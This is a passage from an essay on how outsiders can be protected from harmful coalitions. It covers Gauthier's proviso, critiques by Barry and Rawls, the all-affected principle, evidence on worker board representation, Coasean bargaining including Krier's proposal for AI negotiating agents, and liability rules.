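To protect people whom others have robbed, Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that bargaining must start from a position that nobody reached by taking advantage of others. Suppose a coalition and its neighbours hold 50 each. The coalition seizes 30, which leaves it with 80 and the neighbours with 20, and then proposes a trade that would bring each side 10. The neighbours do well to accept, since they would otherwise stay at 20, but they would still have 20 less than before the seizure. Under Gauthier's proposal, bargaining would start from 50 each, and an even split of the gains from trade would leave each side with 60.

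His reason is practical, since people won't willingly keep to a deal that was forced on them. *24. Morals by Agreement (2009)*, a post on the blog Crawl Across the Ocean, quotes his description of a victim who is offered a deal by the thief who robbed him: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." The local leaders who shunned Coen's assembly on Ambon after the conquest of Banda give this some support. On Banda, however, the Dutch company didn't need the islanders' willing help, because it could bring in slaves.

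Gauthier calls his restriction the proviso, after a condition that John Locke placed on claiming property. It forbids anyone to better his own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) explains that one person worsens another's situation if the other would be better off in his absence, and betters his own through the interaction if he does better than he would have done in the other's absence. A thief violates the proviso because he does better than he would have done without his victim, and the victim would be better off without him.

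Gauthier's proviso may allow pollution that harms outsiders. In his example, people who fish upstream dump waste in a river and kill many of the fish downstream. They would have dumped it even if nobody lived downstream, so they gain nothing from their neighbours' presence and don't violate the proviso. The same is true of the company that earned its owners 10 by polluting a stream and cost the neighbours 50. The proviso therefore forbids plans that profit from the outsiders, such as the conquest of Banda, but not plans that harm them as a side effect. A price-fixing cartel is harder to classify, since customers who overpay for vitamins may still be better off than if the producers had never existed.

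Hubin and Lambeth find other gaps in Gauthier's proviso. A cruel slave owner satisfies it if his slaves would otherwise have belonged to someone crueller. The Dutch company could have made a similar excuse by pointing to its European rivals. Gauthier also lets people worsen others' situations when this is necessary to avoid worsening their own, however unequal the losses. Hubin and Lambeth would require the losses to be in proportion. They also think the proviso sometimes forbids too much. If a good farmer enjoys outdoing a bad one, and the bad one hates being outdone, the good farmer violates the proviso just by working hard.

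The political philosopher Brian Barry objected to basing justice on mutual advantage. According to Cross (2001), Barry argued in *A Theory of Impartial Justice* that the self-interest that leads people to make a mutually beneficial agreement will also lead them to break it whenever they think they can get away with it. Gauthier replied that people do best in the long run if others trust them, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Cross thinks either could be right, but finds it strange to make justice depend on which of them is.

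Barry's other complaint matters more for outsiders. According to *Someone Else's Shoes*, a review in the London Review of Books, he argues that unequal advantage at the start produces unequal advantage at the end, because the weak settle for less when they fear the strong will refuse to deal. Gauthier's proviso excludes stolen goods from the bargain but leaves other advantages in place. The American philosopher John Rawls wanted a stricter starting point. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) explains that Rawls measured gains from an equal division because gains measured from an unjust society carry over the effects of past injustice.

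A strong coalition that doesn't need the outsiders' cooperation has no selfish reason to accept either starting point. Barry's own solution was to look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, but he assumed that people want to be able to justify their conduct to one another. Members who wanted to justify their conduct to outsiders would already have a reason to veto a plan that harmed them.

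### A vote for everyone affected

Another remedy is to give outsiders a say in the decision. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part in making it. Combining this principle with a unanimity rule produces something like Kliemt's collective unanimity without national borders. The plan in which members gain 10 and outsiders lose 30 would then fail.

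The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote is hard to apply because it is circular, as the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes. Suppose some power companies want to dam a river. The farmers downstream would lose their water, so they get a vote. But if they block the dam, the companies may burn coal instead, harming people near the new plant and, through the climate, people on other continents. Goodin concluded that the consistent solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to letting everyone vote on everything.

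A unanimity rule among so many people would stop almost all plans, including good ones, unless side payments won over every objector. Majority voting would avoid this, but it doesn't account for how much each voter stands to lose. If 60 people would each gain 1 and 40 would each lose 10, the plan passes and causes a net loss of 340. Some people affected by a decision, such as future generations, can't vote at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes the imbalance of power between the living and people of the distant future as permanent. A trustee could vote on behalf of future people, but the living would choose the trustee.

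Another difficulty is that once the harm has begun, the people who profit from it would get a veto too, because they would lose by a change. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard raised a version of this objection in a 1960 memo on a draft of *The Calculus of Consent*. According to the Mises Institute's *Rothbard on The Calculus of Consent*, he thought the unanimity rule served to justify whatever the government was already doing. Buchanan and Tullock had argued that even a thief favours laws against stealing, since they protect his own property. Rothbard found this absurd, because a professional thief knows that he gains from weak laws.

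Under a unanimity rule that covered everyone affected, the thief could block the law or sell his consent. Governments have sometimes paid off people who profit from a harm even when no such rule required it. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate the slave owners and gave the enslaved people nothing. Denying a veto to anyone whose gains are unjust would require first deciding who is entitled to what, which is the problem Gauthier's proviso was supposed to solve.

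### Workers on company boards

A milder version of this remedy has existed in Europe for decades. German workers elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's managers. Workers' representatives generally hold a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, the chair, normally a shareholder representative, can break a tie.

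The best evidence on the effects comes from *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining. A 1994 reform ended the one-third rule for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while those founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep their worker directors. Companies founded shortly before and after that date were otherwise much alike, so comparing them shows the effect of the seats. Jäger and colleagues found no effect on wages or on workers' share of company income. Investment did not fall either, although some economists had expected owners to invest less if workers could claim part of the returns. If anything, the companies with worker directors built up more capital.

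Studies of the Nordic countries found similar results. In Norway, people who work for companies with workers on the board earn more and have steadier pay. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to such companies tending to be larger and more unionised, and finds that the board seats have little or no effect after accounting for these differences. In 1991, Finland introduced worker representation in companies with at least 150 employees. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) found that this led to at most small improvements in wages, job security and health, along with slightly higher productivity and slightly better odds of company survival. Interviews suggested that the representatives mainly passed on information.

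*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022), a review of the research, likewise concludes that the effects on workers and companies are either zero or small and positive. Its proposed explanations are that the laws give workers little real authority, that workers in these countries already had informal influence, and that unions and collective bargaining may serve much of the same purpose.

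The first explanation limits what these results can show about vetoes, since directors with a third of the votes can always be outvoted. Shareholders seem to mind more when workers come close to parity. *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2004) found that German companies with equal representation traded at a 31% discount compared with those where workers held a third of the seats. Equal representation applies to larger companies, though, so size may explain part of the gap. The studies suggest that giving affected people a minority vote doesn't paralyse a company, but doesn't win them much either.

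Board seats also protect only the people who get them. Workers share their employer's interest in high prices and may depend on a polluting plant for their jobs. A board of shareholders and workers could unanimously approve a plan that harms people downstream.

### Letting outsiders bargain

Outsiders without a vote may still be able to pay the members to drop a plan. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it would reach an efficient deal whichever side had the legal right. If the members have the right to go ahead with the plan that gives them 10 and costs outsiders 30, the outsiders can pay them to drop it. If the outsiders have the right to be left alone, permission would cost the members more than they would gain, so the plan fails either way. If the plan were worth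 40 to the members, it would go ahead in both cases, but the outsiders would receive between 30 and 40 if they held the right and nothing if they didn't.

Who holds the right therefore determines who ends up richer. If outsiders hold it, members also lose their reason to invent harmful plans just to be paid to drop them.

Bargaining is rarely free, and large groups of people who each lose a little struggle to organise. Suppose the numbers stand for thousands of dollars and the outsiders are 10,000 residents, who would lose $3 each. Stopping the plan saves them $30,000 but requires a payment of at least $10,000, so they gain at most $20,000, or $2 each. If finding one another, agreeing on an offer and collecting the money costs more than $2 each, they are better off accepting the harm. Each resident also has a reason to let the others pay.

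Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove much of this barrier. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of others at once. A delivery truck's agent would see a higher price for driving down a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or choose another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a bargaining group almost instantly and name one price.

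When residents hold the right, one of them may demand an absurd sum. Krier suggests they form a club in which each privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns the answers into a single offer. He says overstating one's price can only kill the deal, because everyone receives the same payment. This is true for most residents, but the one who sets the price can gain by overstating it. Suppose three neighbours would accept 5, 8 and 20, and a developer can afford 30 each. The lowest common price that suits all three is 20, but if the third neighbour claims to need 28, the deal still goes through and she gets 28. Krier also proposes a fee that rises with the price a person claims, which would make exaggeration expensive.

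Easier bargaining would help coalitions as well as their victims. Side payments let a coalition agree on many more plans, and the difficulty of arranging them helps hold real groups back. Agents that could instantly organise 10,000 residents could also settle disputes within a cartel. Some people would have better agents than others, too, and in negotiation games stronger language models took more from weaker ones. Krier proposes publicly funded agents for people who can't afford their own, much like public defenders.

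Krier concedes that bargaining can't settle who starts with which right, which he calls "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". A poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the cash. The deals also need a government to enforce them, and Krier addresses the economist Daron Acemoglu's objection that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later. He hopes that public prices and automated audits would discourage abuse. None of this would have helped the Bandanese, because the company that signed the treaties also commanded the soldiers.

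### Making members pay for the damage

Liability requires no negotiation beforehand, so outsiders don't need to know about a plan in advance. If a court will make a coalition's members pay for the outsiders' loss, a plan that earns the members 10 and does 30 in damage leaves them 20 worse off, so they drop it even if they care nothing for the outsiders. A plan that earns 40 and does the same damage still goes ahead, and the outsiders receive compensation. Members also can't earn anything by threatening outsiders.

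This works only if the members expect to pay. If the victims have a one-in-four chance of discovering the harm and winning damages of 30, the expected cost is 7.5, and a plan worth 10 goes ahead. Courts can make up for missed cases by awarding higher damages in the successful ones. American antitrust law lets the victims of a cartel claim three times their loss, which would raise the expected cost to 22.5. Leniency for members who confess also raises the chance of discovery, although large damages claims can make them less willing to confess.

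A group can't pay more than it owns. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. In the earlier plant example, the owners rejected a safety system costing 8 that would have prevented a 10% chance of an accident costing them 30 and other people 100. Under full liability, they would buy it. But if the company would have only 40 left after its own loss, the system would save the owners only 0.1 × (30 + 40) = 7 on average, and they would reject it. They would buy it only if the company could pay the victims more than 50.

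Liability can also give members a reason to veto plans that harm outsiders. Suppose five members each gain 2 from the plan that costs outsiders 30, and four of them keep their assets where no court can reach them. If each member owes only a fifth of the damage, the member with reachable assets pays 6 and loses 4 overall. The others can compensate him out of their combined gain of 8, so the plan passes. If the victims may collect the whole 30 from any member, which lawyers call joint and several liability, he faces a loss of 28, more than the others can cover, and vetoes the plan. One member with reachable assets is then enough to protect the outsiders. A coalition that expects this will prefer members whose assets courts cannot reach.

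Some coalitions are beyond the reach of courts. The States General could have held the Dutch company to account, but it had founded the company partly to wage war. In 1981 an American appeals court declined to decide a trade union's price-fixing suit against OPEC, because ruling on the acts of foreign governments could have interfered with diplomacy. Compensation also does little for people who have been killed, and no group could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic. Krier thinks the state must forbid such acts in advance, because nobody can put a price on them.
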